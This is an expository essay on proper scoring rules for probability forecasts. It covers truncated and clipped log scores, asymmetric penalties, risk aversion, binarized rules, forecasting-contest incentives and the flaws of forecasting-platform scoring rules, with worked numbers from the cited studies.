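In an ordinary multiple-choice test, a student who is sure of an answer and one who barely leans towards it tick the same box. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) studied strictly proper rules for tests in which students instead give a probability for each answer. The log rule is attractive for these tests because its score depends only on the probability given to the right answer. When there are more than two answers, it is the only strictly proper rule with this property, according to *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement* (Shuford and Brown, 1974). Under the Brier rule, a student's score also depends on how she divided the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

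But a teacher can't give a student a mark of minus infinity. Rippey (1986), in *A computer program for administering and scoring confidence tests*, credits the 1966 paper with the "truncated logarithmic scoring function", a log rule that stops before it reaches zero. Shuford and Brown set out a version that restricts every response to at least some small value d, such as 1%. With k possible answers and a probability r on the right one, the student scores

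50·log₁₀(k·r)

A student who spreads her probability evenly scores 0. With two answers, the scores run from about +15 for certainty in the right answer to about −85 for certainty in the wrong one. A student who knows nothing but claims to be certain therefore loses 35 points on average. With three answers, the range is +24 to −76, and the same student loses almost 43 points on average.

Shuford and Brown accept that the restriction sacrifices some accuracy in measuring very small probabilities, and they suggest a much smaller d when those matter. If students must keep every response at 1% or more, a student whose beliefs all lie within the permitted range has no reason to misreport them. But the worked examples include a student who puts 100% on one of three answers. She gets the full +24 if it is right and −76, the score for 1%, if it is wrong. This scoring puts a floor inside the logarithm,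 so a student who thinks an answer has a 2% chance does best to give it zero. She would gain only about 0.13 points on average, on a scale that spans 100, so Rippey's statement that the rule provides incentives for honest reporting is close enough for a classroom test.

### Limits on forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public events, limits the reports themselves. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, forecasts on yes/no questions must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%. The site bases its scores on the log score. Its Baseline score gives 0 for a report of 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast:

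100 × (log₂ P + 1)

where P is the probability given to what happened. The limits keep this score between −897 and +99.9, so one confident mistake cancels about nine near-perfect forecasts. A forecaster who believes 0.01% must report at least 0.1%. If she reports exactly that, her expected log score is only about 0.0007 lower than if she could have reported her belief. Her readers lose more, since they can't tell whether she means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

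For questions with a numerical answer, a Metaculus forecaster submits a curve that shows how likely each value is. The site adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve, on a scale where a completely flat forecast has a height of about 1, and limits the peak to about 35. Metaculus describes the score as proper, which is right if we count the curve with the added layer as the forecaster's report. If we count the curve without it, she should make that curve very slightly sharper than her belief, so that the added layer brings it back to her belief. Bracher found a much larger incentive of the same kind in the FluSight score, which blurred forecasts over neighbouring bins.

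Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, has often ranked entrants by log loss, the log score with its sign reversed. Google's *One Shining AI Moment* announced one such contest, which offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting college basketball games. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, notes that contests like Kaggle's often clip submitted probabilities to keep them at least 10⁻¹⁵ from 0 and 1. Analytics Vidhya's *Using Platt Scaling and Isotonic Regression to Minimize LogLoss Error in R* (2016) reproduces code for the Kaggle metric that clips the prediction first and then takes both logarithms from the clipped value, a scoring rule that is proper for yes/no questions.

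A lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ on probabilities prevents an infinite loss but protects entrants little. An entrant who is certain and wrong still loses 34.5 points. In a contest with 50 questions, that single mistake adds 0.69 to the entrant's average loss, which is as much as the whole average loss of someone who answers 50% every time.

Clipping is also common elsewhere. On the forum of DrivenData, another contest platform, a user asked how the score avoids the logarithm of zero (Washier, in *0's and Logarithmic Loss Metric*), and someone replied that the platform clips the probabilities. Older documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, describes the same step.

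Forecasters sometimes limit their own predictions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports on a survey of people who entered automated forecasters in a tournament in autumn 2025. Among the winners, setting a maximum and minimum for the predictions was the practice most strongly related to success, with a correlation of 0.48. This doesn't show that the limits caused the success, because careful entrants may have both used them and done other things well. Setting such limits is consistent with propriety, since a forecaster whose 99.9% forecasts have come true only 97% of the time shouldn't believe her first number.

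### What bounded rules give up

A client who picks the Brier or spherical rule doesn't need to clip anything, but these rules hardly distinguish between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% has a Brier loss of 0.9801, and one who gave it 0.01% has a loss of 0.9998. Their log losses are 4.6 and 9.2.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities when the event doesn't happen. Suppose two engineers each forecast whether 1,000 dams will fail this year. One reports 1% for every dam, which implies ten failures a year, and the other reports 0.01%, which implies one every ten years. If no dam fails, both have an average Brier loss of 0.000 to three decimal places, while their average log losses are 0.010 and 0.000.

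Suppose the second engineer is right about the dams. Under the Brier rule, reporting 1% instead of 0.01% raises the expected loss by about 0.0001, which is about 1/400 of the increase from reporting 90% when one believes 70%. Under the log rule, the fraction is about 1/16. An engineer paid according to the Brier rule would have little reason to spend money on a survey that distinguishes 1% from 0.01%.

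Every bounded proper rule has this weakness to some degree. If a forecaster's report for an event that then happens is halved from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the log rule adds 0.69 to the loss with each halving. Under a bounded rule, the increases can't add up to more than the maximum loss, so they must eventually become negligible.

In Schervish's construction, the log rule's weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) grows so fast near 0 and 1 that the loss has no upper limit. A weight of 1/√(t(1 − t)) still emphasizes the extremes more than the Brier rule's equal weights do, but it keeps the loss finite. When the event happens, lowering the forecast from 1% to 0.01% raises the loss by about 11% of this rule's range, compared with 2% for Brier. With the log rule clipped at 0.01%, the same change raises the loss by half the range, but every forecast below 0.01% then gets the same score. A client who knows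 the smallest probability that would affect a decision can set the clipping limit just below it.

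## Heavier penalties for overconfidence

A client who relied on a confident forecast that turned out wrong may want to penalize overconfidence more heavily. The client could multiply the loss whenever a claim is false, add a fixed penalty for false claims stated above some level of confidence, or choose a strictly proper rule that penalizes overstating a probability more than understating it. People call all three asymmetric penalties, but only the strictly proper rule ensures that the forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

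### Multiplying the loss on false claims

Suppose the client uses the Brier loss but multiplies it by k when the claim is false. The forecaster's expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + k(1 − q)p²

The derivative is zero at

p\* = q/(q + k(1 − q))

With the log rule, the expected loss is −q ln p − k(1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest at the same p. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) proves that the formula holds for every differentiable, strictly proper rule for yes/no events. The forecaster states the odds she believes divided by k.

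| Belief | Best report, k = 2 | Best report, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 67% | 44% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% |

The multiplier lowers every report, including those below 50%. When k is 2, a forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance of rain reports 11%, which makes her sound surer than she is that it will stay dry.

The client might instead try to discourage overconfidence in both directions by doubling the Brier loss of any report on the wrong side of 50%, but this works even less well. A report of exactly 50% is on neither side, so its loss is always 0.25. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects to lose at least 0.267 with any report above 50%, so she does best to report 50%. The same is true for anyone whose belief is between about 18% and 82%.

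A reader who knows k can undo the simple multiplier, because each belief leads to a different report:

q = kp/(kp + 1 − p)

With k = 2, this turns a report of 67% back into 80%. Caplin and colleagues tested the formula on neural networks that estimate the chance of pneumonia from chest X-rays, using 112,120 images. The most extreme setting penalized a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. That makes k = 1/99, so the formula predicts that a network will output 50% when the chance is 1%. The networks' scores followed the predicted curves closely, and the inverse formula brought them back near the observed pneumonia rates. The comparison is by eye, from graphs, but it suggests that training can produce the best report under an improper rule without anyone calculating what that report is. Undoing such a large weight also requires precise reports, since a reported 99%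 converts to 50% and a reported 99.9% converts to 91%.

If a scoring rule multiplies the score for some outcomes by zero, no reader can undo the effect. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe this happening when the public judges forecasters only after a disaster, which gives ordinary outcomes no weight. Always predicting calamity then becomes a good strategy. In their simulation, a forecaster with the best available information had an average log loss of 1.22, against 5.90 for one who deliberately forecast far too high. When they counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the losses were 2.30 and 1.88, so the exaggerated forecasts scored better.

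### A fine above a threshold

Now suppose the client keeps the ordinary Brier loss but adds a fine of 0.1 whenever a claim stated above 80% is false. (A fine for wrong answers in a test that allows abstaining is a different device, because it affects whether to answer at all.)

For a report above 80%, the expected loss is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)² + 0.1(1 − q)

If the forecaster believes more than 80%, her best report above the threshold is her belief, which makes the middle term zero but leaves the expected fine. If she reports exactly 80%, she avoids the fine and pays (q − 0.8)² for misreporting. Reporting 80% is better when

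(q − 0.8)² < 0.1(1 − q)

At a belief of 90%, both sides equal 0.01. Everyone whose belief is between 80% and 90% therefore reports 80%, and everyone else reports honestly.

| Belief | Expected fine if honest | Cost of reporting 80% | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.0190 | 0.0001 | 80% |
| 85% | 0.0150 | 0.0025 | 80% |
| 89% | 0.0110 | 0.0081 | 80% |
| 95% | 0.0050 | 0.0225 | 95% |

Even a fine of 0.01 causes bunching by making everyone whose belief is between 80% and 84% report 80%. A reader with a long record of forecasts might find that claims stated at 80% come true 85% of the time, but no formula can separate the claims the forecaster thought were 81% likely from those she thought were 89% likely.

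The client can keep the fine and restore strict propriety by adding a bonus of 0.025 whenever a claim stated above 80% is true. Stating more than 80% then carries an expected net penalty of 0.1(1 − q) − 0.025q, which is positive for beliefs below 80% and negative for beliefs above it. This is the umbrella construction again, with extra weight on people whose threshold is 80%.

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) studies classifiers that give a probability to each of several classes, and adds a fixed penalty to the Brier score when the top-ranked class is wrong. The penalty is meant to ensure that every correct classification scores better than every incorrect one, which the Brier score alone doesn't guarantee. With three classes, and squared errors summed over the classes, any penalty above 1/6 is enough. The rule stays strictly proper without a separate bonus because ranking the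 most likely class first also minimizes the expected penalty.

This result depends on how the rule treats ties. If a tie counts as correct whenever the true class is among those tied, a forecaster who believes two classes have probabilities of 51% and 49% can report 50% for each and always avoid the penalty. Doing so raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.0002. Ahmadian prevents this by breaking ties in a fixed order, and notes that the code released with an earlier paper on such penalties resolves ties in favour of the correct class.

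### Proper rules with uneven penalties

As in the earlier example of a 70% chance of rain, the log rule penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount. If a forecaster believes the chance is 80%, reporting 90% raises the expected penalty by 0.044, while reporting 70% raises it by 0.026. Under the Brier rule, either report raises it by 0.01.

The difference matters to a forecaster who can't state her belief exactly. Suppose a form offers only 70% and 90%. She should choose 90% if her belief is above 80% under the Brier rule, or above 81.4% under the log rule. Or suppose she has trouble putting a number on a vague feeling, so her report is equally likely to land ten points above or below her target. If she believes 80%, she should aim for 80% under the Brier rule and about 77% under the log rule. Aiming for 77% instead of 80% lowers her expected log penalty by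 about 0.005 per forecast.

Being unsure of the right probability doesn't have this effect. If she thinks the chance of rain is either 70% or 90%, and that the two are equally likely, her overall probability of rain is 80%. Reporting 80% is then best under both rules.

The choice of rule can determine whether a forecaster counts as overconfident. Neyman proposes calling a forecaster overconfident if her own forecasts imply a better expected score than she gets. Suppose a forecaster assigns 99% to half of her claims, of which 97% come true, and 60% to the other half, of which 75% come true. She scores worse than her forecasts imply under the log rule, because it penalizes the misses at 99% so heavily, but better than they imply under the Brier rule. By Neyman's definition, she is therefore overconfident under the log rule and underconfident under the Brier rule.

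### Winkler's asymmetric rules

The Brier and log rules are also symmetric in that an honest forecaster expects her worst score when she believes the probability is 50%. *Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) developed strictly proper rules that can put this low point elsewhere, since 50% is often a poor description of knowing nothing. Where it rains on 10% of days, anyone can forecast 10%, and a forecaster who says 50% is using more information than that.

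Winkler's method starts from a symmetric rule and a baseline probability c, such as the long-run frequency of rain. In the quadratic version, the scores are

if it rains: [(1 − c)² − (1 − p)²]/T

if it stays dry: [c² − p²]/T

where T is (1 − c)² for reports of at least c and c² for reports below it. Reporting the baseline always scores 0, and being certain and right always scores 1. An honest forecaster with belief q expects (q − c)²/T. With a baseline of 10%, she expects 0.25 for a belief of 55%, which is halfway from the baseline to certainty of rain. She also expects 0.25 for a belief of 5%, halfway to certainty of dry weather.

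With the 10% baseline, this rule penalizes false certainty of a dry day much more than false certainty of rain. A forecaster who reports 0% and sees rain scores −19, while one who reports 100% and sees a dry day scores −1.2. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score, because the expected score from honest reports is a strictly convex function of the probability of rain. That function is lowest at the baseline.

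Winkler's method was meant to measure skill and make scores more comparable between places. He applied the quadratic rule to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice* (2016) distinguishes this aim from accounting for some errors being more harmful than others. The baseline is what an uninformed person would forecast, which need not be related to how much harm a wrong forecast does. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) extends Winkler's method from yes/no events to forecasts of quantities.

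### Forecasts of quantities under distribution shift

A forecaster can give a probability distribution for a quantity such as next week's deaths from a disease, and that distribution may be too wide or too narrow. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that many proper scoring rules penalize these errors unequally. It compares a forecast stretched by some factor with one shrunk by the same factor.

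The continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss takes the Brier loss for the question "will the number be at most x?" and adds it up over every x. It always favours the shrunken forecast. A quadratic loss based on the height of the probability curve always favours the stretched one, and the spherical loss treats them equally. The log loss favours stretching for normal, exponential and several other common families, but favours shrinking for at least one. When a forecast has the right shape and width but is shifted, all these losses penalise upward and downward shifts of the same size equally, although the log loss does so only if the distribution is symmetric.

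Under the CRP loss, forecasting a width of 2 when the truth is 1 gives twice the loss of forecasting 0.5. The proof takes two steps. First, swapping forecast and truth doesn't change this loss, so forecasting 2 when the truth is 1 gives the same loss as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. Second, forecasting 1 when the truth is 2 is the same error as forecasting 0.5 when the truth is 1, with everything doubled in size, and that doubling also doubles the loss.

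These asymmetries affect rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues examined ten leading teams that forecast weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states. The four teams with the widest forecasts ranked an average of 2 places higher under the log loss than under the CRP loss, and the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places lower. The leading teams in a retail sales competition showed a similar pattern. Ten teams is a small sample, but a more controlled comparison used 30 climate models' simulations of extreme temperatures. For every model, replacing distributions that were too wide with ones too narrow by the same factor improved the average CRP loss, and replacing distributions that were too narrow with ones too wide by the same factor improved the average log loss.

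The same paper then covers how a forecaster should choose a forecast when conditions may change after she has studied the past. She knows the past distribution exactly. The new distribution belongs to the same family, but its scale may have changed and is equally likely to have grown or shrunk by any given factor. Her forecast must also come from that family.

Take waiting times between storms that followed an exponential distribution with a mean of one week. Next season, the mean is equally likely to be two weeks or half a week. The formulas in the paper give these results:

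| Loss | Extra loss for forecasting 2 weeks when the mean is 1 | Extra loss for forecasting half a week when the mean is 1 | Best forecast mean under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.193 | 0.307 | 1.25 weeks |
| CRP | 0.167 | 0.083 | 1.14 weeks |
| Quadratic | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.88 weeks |

For a fixed true mean, the CRP loss is smaller when a forecaster understates the mean than when she overstates it by the same factor. But when she is unsure of the mean, she does best to raise her forecast. A forecast of one week loses more if the true mean is two weeks than if it is half a week, so she moves her forecast towards two weeks.

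Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging, but it doesn't contradict propriety. If the forecaster could report any distribution, her best report would be an equal mix of the two possible distributions, which is what she believes once she allows for the shift. She leans one way only because she has to stay within the exponential family. With a yes/no event, she can report the mix, because a mix of two probabilities is also a probability. Suppose the past odds of rain were 4 to 1, or 80%, and may now have doubled or halved. The chance is then 88.9% or 66.7%, and her belief is the average, 77.8%. The theorems therefore give her no reason to misreport a single probability, though a possible shift may be a good reason to change her belief.

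### Where the user's costs belong

Overconfidence can do more harm than underconfidence. Someone who sees "95%" may act without the further checking that "75%" would probably prompt. A client might accept stated confidence that is too low in order to prevent overconfidence.

But the user should allow for these costs when deciding, and needs an honest probability to do so. Suppose acting on a false claim costs nine times as much as ignoring a true one. The user should then act only when the probability is above 90%. If the client has also doubled the loss on false claims, the forecaster will report more than 90% only when their belief is above 94.7%, so the costs are counted once in the scoring and again in the decision. A user with a threshold of 60% needs a different adjustment, so no single multiplier can suit both.

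There is also some evidence that a model learns less when unequal penalties for errors are built into its training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify chest X-rays and everyday images, mostly with errors on one class counting 99 times as much as errors on the others. They compared this with training on the ordinary log loss and applying the weights to the predictions afterwards. Adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss on average in all seven comparisons, by between 1.4% and 27%, even though the other networks had been trained on that loss. For pneumonia, the average loss fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Decisions based on the adjusted predictions were equally good or slightly better.

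Autor and colleagues attribute this to weaker incentives to learn. With a weight of 99, a network that estimates the chance of pneumonia at 50% minimizes its expected loss by stating 99%, and if it estimates 90%, by stating 99.9%. Learning to tell such cases apart then reduces the loss very little. Their experiments used image classifiers and very large weights, so they don't show that doubling a penalty would do noticeable harm, or that a language model's stated confidence would respond in the same way. Weighted training still beat ordinary training when nobody adjusted the predictions afterwards, so the greater seriousness of some errors had to be accounted for either during training or after it.

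The case for a penalty is stronger when users can't or won't work out their own thresholds. Even then, the publisher can collect honest probabilities, then add a warning or a more cautious figure and keep the original for users with other needs. If the client mainly needs accuracy at certain probabilities or in extreme outcomes, a proper rule can put more weight there. But in simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on weighted rules were generally no better at telling good forecasts from bad ones than tests based on ordinary rules.

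## When the forecaster has more at stake than the score

A strictly proper rule does not guarantee honesty when the forecaster dislikes risk, wants to beat a rival, cares what the client does with the forecast, or can change the event by forecasting it. In each case, the best report for the forecaster can be far from what they believe.

### Risk aversion

Suppose the client pays $1 minus the Brier loss in dollars. A forecaster who believes there is an 80% chance of rain and says so gets 96 cents if it rains and 36 cents if it stays dry. If she reports 74%, she gets 93 cents if it rains and 45 cents if it stays dry. Her average payment falls by about a third of a cent, but the gap between the two payments shrinks, so she may prefer to report 74% if she dislikes risk.

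Economists describe her attitude to risk with a utility function u, which gives the value she puts on each amount of money, and assume that she maximizes its expected value. Setting the derivative with respect to her report to zero gives

p\*/(1 − p\*) = q/(1 − q) × u′(payment if it rains)/u′(payment if it stays dry)

where u′ is the value to her of a little more money on top of that payment. If she values every cent equally, the last ratio is 1 and she reports her belief. If she is risk-averse, an extra cent matters less to her when she is already getting more. She gets more in the outcome she thinks likelier, so the ratio pulls her report towards 50%.

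A common example is square-root utility, under which a coin toss for $1 is worth only 25 cents to her.

| Belief | Best report |
|---|---|
| 60% | 58% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 96% |

This is a lot of risk aversion for such small sums, and it assumes that she considers the payment separately from the rest of her money. If she had $1,000 in the bank and her utility were the square root of her total money, her report of an 80% belief would shift by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Still, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) says that participants in experiments tended to report probabilities too close to 50% under the quadratic (Brier) rule, and that researchers came to blame risk aversion.

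One response is to measure the distortion and correct for it. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, proposed a correction for both risk attitudes and people's tendency to overweight or underweight probabilities. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, extended the theory of proper scoring rules to people who don't maximize expected utility. Their method uses reports about events with known probabilities. If a participant reports 74% for an event that she knows has an 80% chance, the researcher can read a later report of 74% as a belief of 80%. The later questions can be about anything, such as whether it snowed in Amsterdam in March 1861, an example from the paper's experimental instructions.

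Offerman and colleagues showed in an experiment that the method is feasible, but it is laborious because the researcher needs a separate correction curve for each person, with enough points to cover the whole range. It also relies on the person treating a known chance and an uncertain belief the same way, or on the researcher measuring the difference.

### Paying in lottery tickets

Another response is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, describe a simple way to do this. The client works out the forecaster's Brier loss, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and gives her the prize if the loss is smaller than the number. A loss of 0.04 therefore gives her a 96% chance of the prize. If she believes q and reports p, her overall chance of winning is

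1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

which is highest at p = q. There are only two possible payments, so her attitude to risk no longer matters. Whether she is cautious or reckless, she should want the better chance of the larger one. Sandroni and Shmaya apply the same principle to proper scoring rules in general.

The binarized rule soon became the preferred method in experimental economics, but Danz and colleagues found that participants reported less honestly when they could see how it worked. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, and then asked for that chance. The prize was $8. Since the students already knew the answer, anything else counted as a false report. (They went on to make harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn.)

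All the students read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw how their chance of winning under each urn changed as they moved a slider. A second group saw this too, and had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group saw no numbers. Each group had about 60 students, who each made ten reports.

| What students saw | False reports when the chance was 50% | False reports for other chances | Of all reports for other chances, moved towards 50% | Of all reports for other chances, moved towards the nearer extreme |
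|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Chances and a calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No numbers | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

False reports in the first group were off by 17 percentage points on average. Another group of 60 saw no numbers at first but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

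Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain this, since Danz and colleagues measured students' risk attitudes separately and found that they didn't predict who misreported. A more likely explanation is the way the chances of winning change with the report. With a known chance of 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The overall chance falls by only one percentage point, from 84% to 83%, but a student who doesn't combine the two figures sees a loss of 5 points and a gain of 15. Several students had noticed that reporting 50% guarantees a 75% chance whichever urn it is, and one wrote that they mostly stuck to it. The calculator helped, though Danz and colleagues estimate that the failure to combine the figures accounts for only about a quarter of the false reports in the first group. They also offered other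 participants the same pairs of chances without mentioning beliefs, and most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition and used the binarized rule to measure participants' confidence. When participants did not see the numbers, they found, like the original study, that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain why men entered more tournaments. When participants saw the numbers, the gender gap in confidence disappeared and confidence no longer helped explain entry.

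A *Replication Report* on the study confirms the bias towards the centre, though it reanalysed the original data and did not run a new experiment. Some evidence also suggests that paying for honesty makes little difference online. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which incentive-compatible methods didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

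The practical advice is to tell people truthfully that honesty is best and keep the formula available for anyone who wants it. In the group that wasn't shown the numbers, only one of the 60 students asked for the formula. But those students had $8 at stake and no reason to look for a trick. A professional forecaster with more money at stake will probably read the formula, and her client then needs her to understand it properly.

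Lottery tickets also don't help if she has a stake in the event itself. Suppose rain would ruin her other business that day, so that the prize would be worth twice as much to her if it rains. She then does best to report double the odds she believes, which turns a belief of 80% into a report of 89%. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, proposes a test for this kind of misreporting. Suppose a Democrat has reported the chance that her party's candidate will win. The researcher lets her choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her either both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. The second gives her either the prize or the donation. The donation makes the candidate's victory more likely, so if the prize is worth more to her when he wins, she wants the two together. Tsakas proves that someone who chooses the first toss has reported more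 than she believes, and someone who chooses the second has reported less. The test takes only one extra question, but it shows only the direction of the misreport.

### Prizes for the top places

Two forecasters each believe there is a 60% chance of rain. A client will give a prize to whoever has the lower Brier loss, and will toss a coin if they tie. If both report 60%, each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one of them reports 61%, she wins whenever it rains, so her chance rises to 60%. The other can respond with 62%, and so on until both report 100%. Neither then gains by lowering her report, because the lower report wins only if it stays dry, which has a 40% chance. They would also report 100% if they both believed 51% or 99%, so the client learns only that they think rain is more likely than not.

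Even a tiny prize for coming first can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event is 60% likely, and the client pays each of them $1 minus the Brier loss, plus a bonus for the better score, with ties broken by a coin flip. If one reports 61% while the other reports 60%, her expected score payment falls by a hundredth of a cent, but her chance of the bonus rises from 50% to 60%. Any bonus above a tenth of a cent therefore makes the exaggeration worthwhile. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed a game in which two forecasters care about both a proper score and being the best. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), Lichtendahl and Winkler found that the forecasters typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

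Forecasters with different beliefs have a similar incentive to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues consider a forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival who reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting more than 90% raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled the other entrants' submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, the places that paid prize money. One winner's account doesn't show how common this strategy is, but it does show that a contest can lead a skilled forecaster to spend time on predicting rivals' entries that he could have spent on the games.

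The incentive to exaggerate weakens as the number of questions grows, because a forecaster who exaggerates on all of them will usually fall behind. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a contest of five questions with numerical answers, in which one forecaster knew the true distribution for every question and competed against 30 others. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, compared with the 9.7% expected from luck alone. Distorting her forecast on one question raised her chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting any one of them helped her much less.

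Exaggeration may even help a client who averages the forecasts. When forecasters share some of their information, a simple average of honest reports may not be extreme enough. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) showed, in a model with such shared information, that the average of contest forecasts was more accurate than the average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that the best methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can make good use of honest reports.

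### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. In a contest on the single question of whether it will rain, with the rivals' reports fixed, each possible report either wins or loses if it rains, and either wins or loses if it stays dry. There are infinitely many possible reports but only four combinations of results, so many different reports must have exactly the same chance of winning.

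Their solution is a lottery. In a contest with n forecasters, each starts with a chance of 1/n, and the organiser adjusts it by how much her score beats the average of the others:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (her score − average score of the others)

The score here is 1 minus the Brier loss, or any other strictly proper score between 0 and 1. The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she can improve her chance only by improving her own expected score, which is highest when she reports honestly. By her own estimate, the forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%. The lottery also removes the problem of risk aversion, for the same reason the binarized rule does.

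But this lottery hardly favours the best forecaster, whose chance of winning is at most twice an equal share. Witkowski and colleagues propose that contests with many questions run a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. The method requires that the questions be independent and that the forecasters believe they are.

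The lottery's chance of picking the better forecaster approaches 100% slowly as questions are added. Suppose the true chance is 70% on every question, and one forecaster always reports 70% while another always reports 90%. Ranking them by total Brier loss would pick the better one 95% of the time after about 57 questions. If the prize instead goes to whoever wins the most lotteries, with one held per question, reaching 95% would take about 1,700 questions, because the better forecaster wins only 52% of the lotteries. An organiser with 50 questions therefore has to choose between a ranking that distorts the reports a little and a lottery that often gives the prize to the wrong person. Forecasters may also object to losing because of a random draw.

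Sempere and Lawsen suggest a similar lottery, but point out that it may not be enough if forecasters care more about prestige than money. A forecaster who wants to be known as the best still has a reason to exaggerate, especially if she can enter many contests and publicize only her good results. They suggest keeping winners anonymous, which would require larger cash prizes to make up for the lost prestige.

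### Platform rules in 2021

Sempere and Lawsen also found problems in the rules that three forecasting platforms used in 2021. The platforms may have changed their rules since, so these findings are best read as examples of what can go wrong.

The largest distortion was at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and CSET-Foretell, a similar site for questions about technology and security. Both let forecasters update their reports and averaged the daily Brier losses over the period a question was open. But a question such as "Will the prime minister leave office this year?" closes as soon as the answer is yes. The reports from the first two weeks therefore make up the whole score if he leaves at the end of the second week, but only 2/52 of it if he stays all year.

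Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that he will leave in the first two weeks and no chance after that. Her expected loss from a report of p in those weeks is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest at p = 74%. This is the multiplied Brier loss from the previous section, with errors on a "no" counting only 1/26 as much as errors on a "yes". For a question that could last two years and has a 1% chance of ending on the first day, the best first report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, apparently because they entered the belief as 1 instead of 0.01.)

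They point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the consensus on Good Judgment Open started much higher than seemed reasonable. They don't think anyone inflated it deliberately. Forecasters may have learned from experience that high early reports improved their scores. A single question is weak evidence, since the crowd could have overestimated the chance for ordinary reasons.

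The fix is to divide by the question's planned length instead of the time it was open. Two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score no matter when the question closes, and the rule is proper again. Good Judgment's staff told Sempere and Lawsen that they had raised the flaw during an earlier US government tournament, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company's private platform for its best forecasters used a proper rule.

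Other incentives affected which questions people answered. Someone who wants a low average Brier loss should avoid hard questions. If her average is 0.16, she should skip any question where the chance is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the chance exactly, because her expected loss on it would be above 0.16. Metaculus points had the opposite effect, rewarding people for answering as many questions as possible. Lawsen and Sempere thought that a newcomer who copied the community's median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months.

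Prizes also discouraged people from sharing what they knew. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster reported commenting less over time, particularly in tournaments with prize money. This may matter more to the organiser than a few points of exaggeration, because a forecaster who withholds a useful fact makes everyone else's forecasts worse.

### Reports that trigger a decision

A forecaster who also rents out tents has a conflict of interest. Suppose a client pays her $100 minus 100 times her Brier loss, and will also rent her tent if she reports at least an 80% chance of rain. Her profit on the tent is $4, which equals the payment she would lose from an extra 0.04 of Brier loss. If she believes the chance of rain is q, reporting 80% instead of q adds (0.8 − q)² to her expected loss. For q below 80%, this is less than 0.04 when q is above 60%, so she reports 80% whenever her belief is between 60%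 and 80%.

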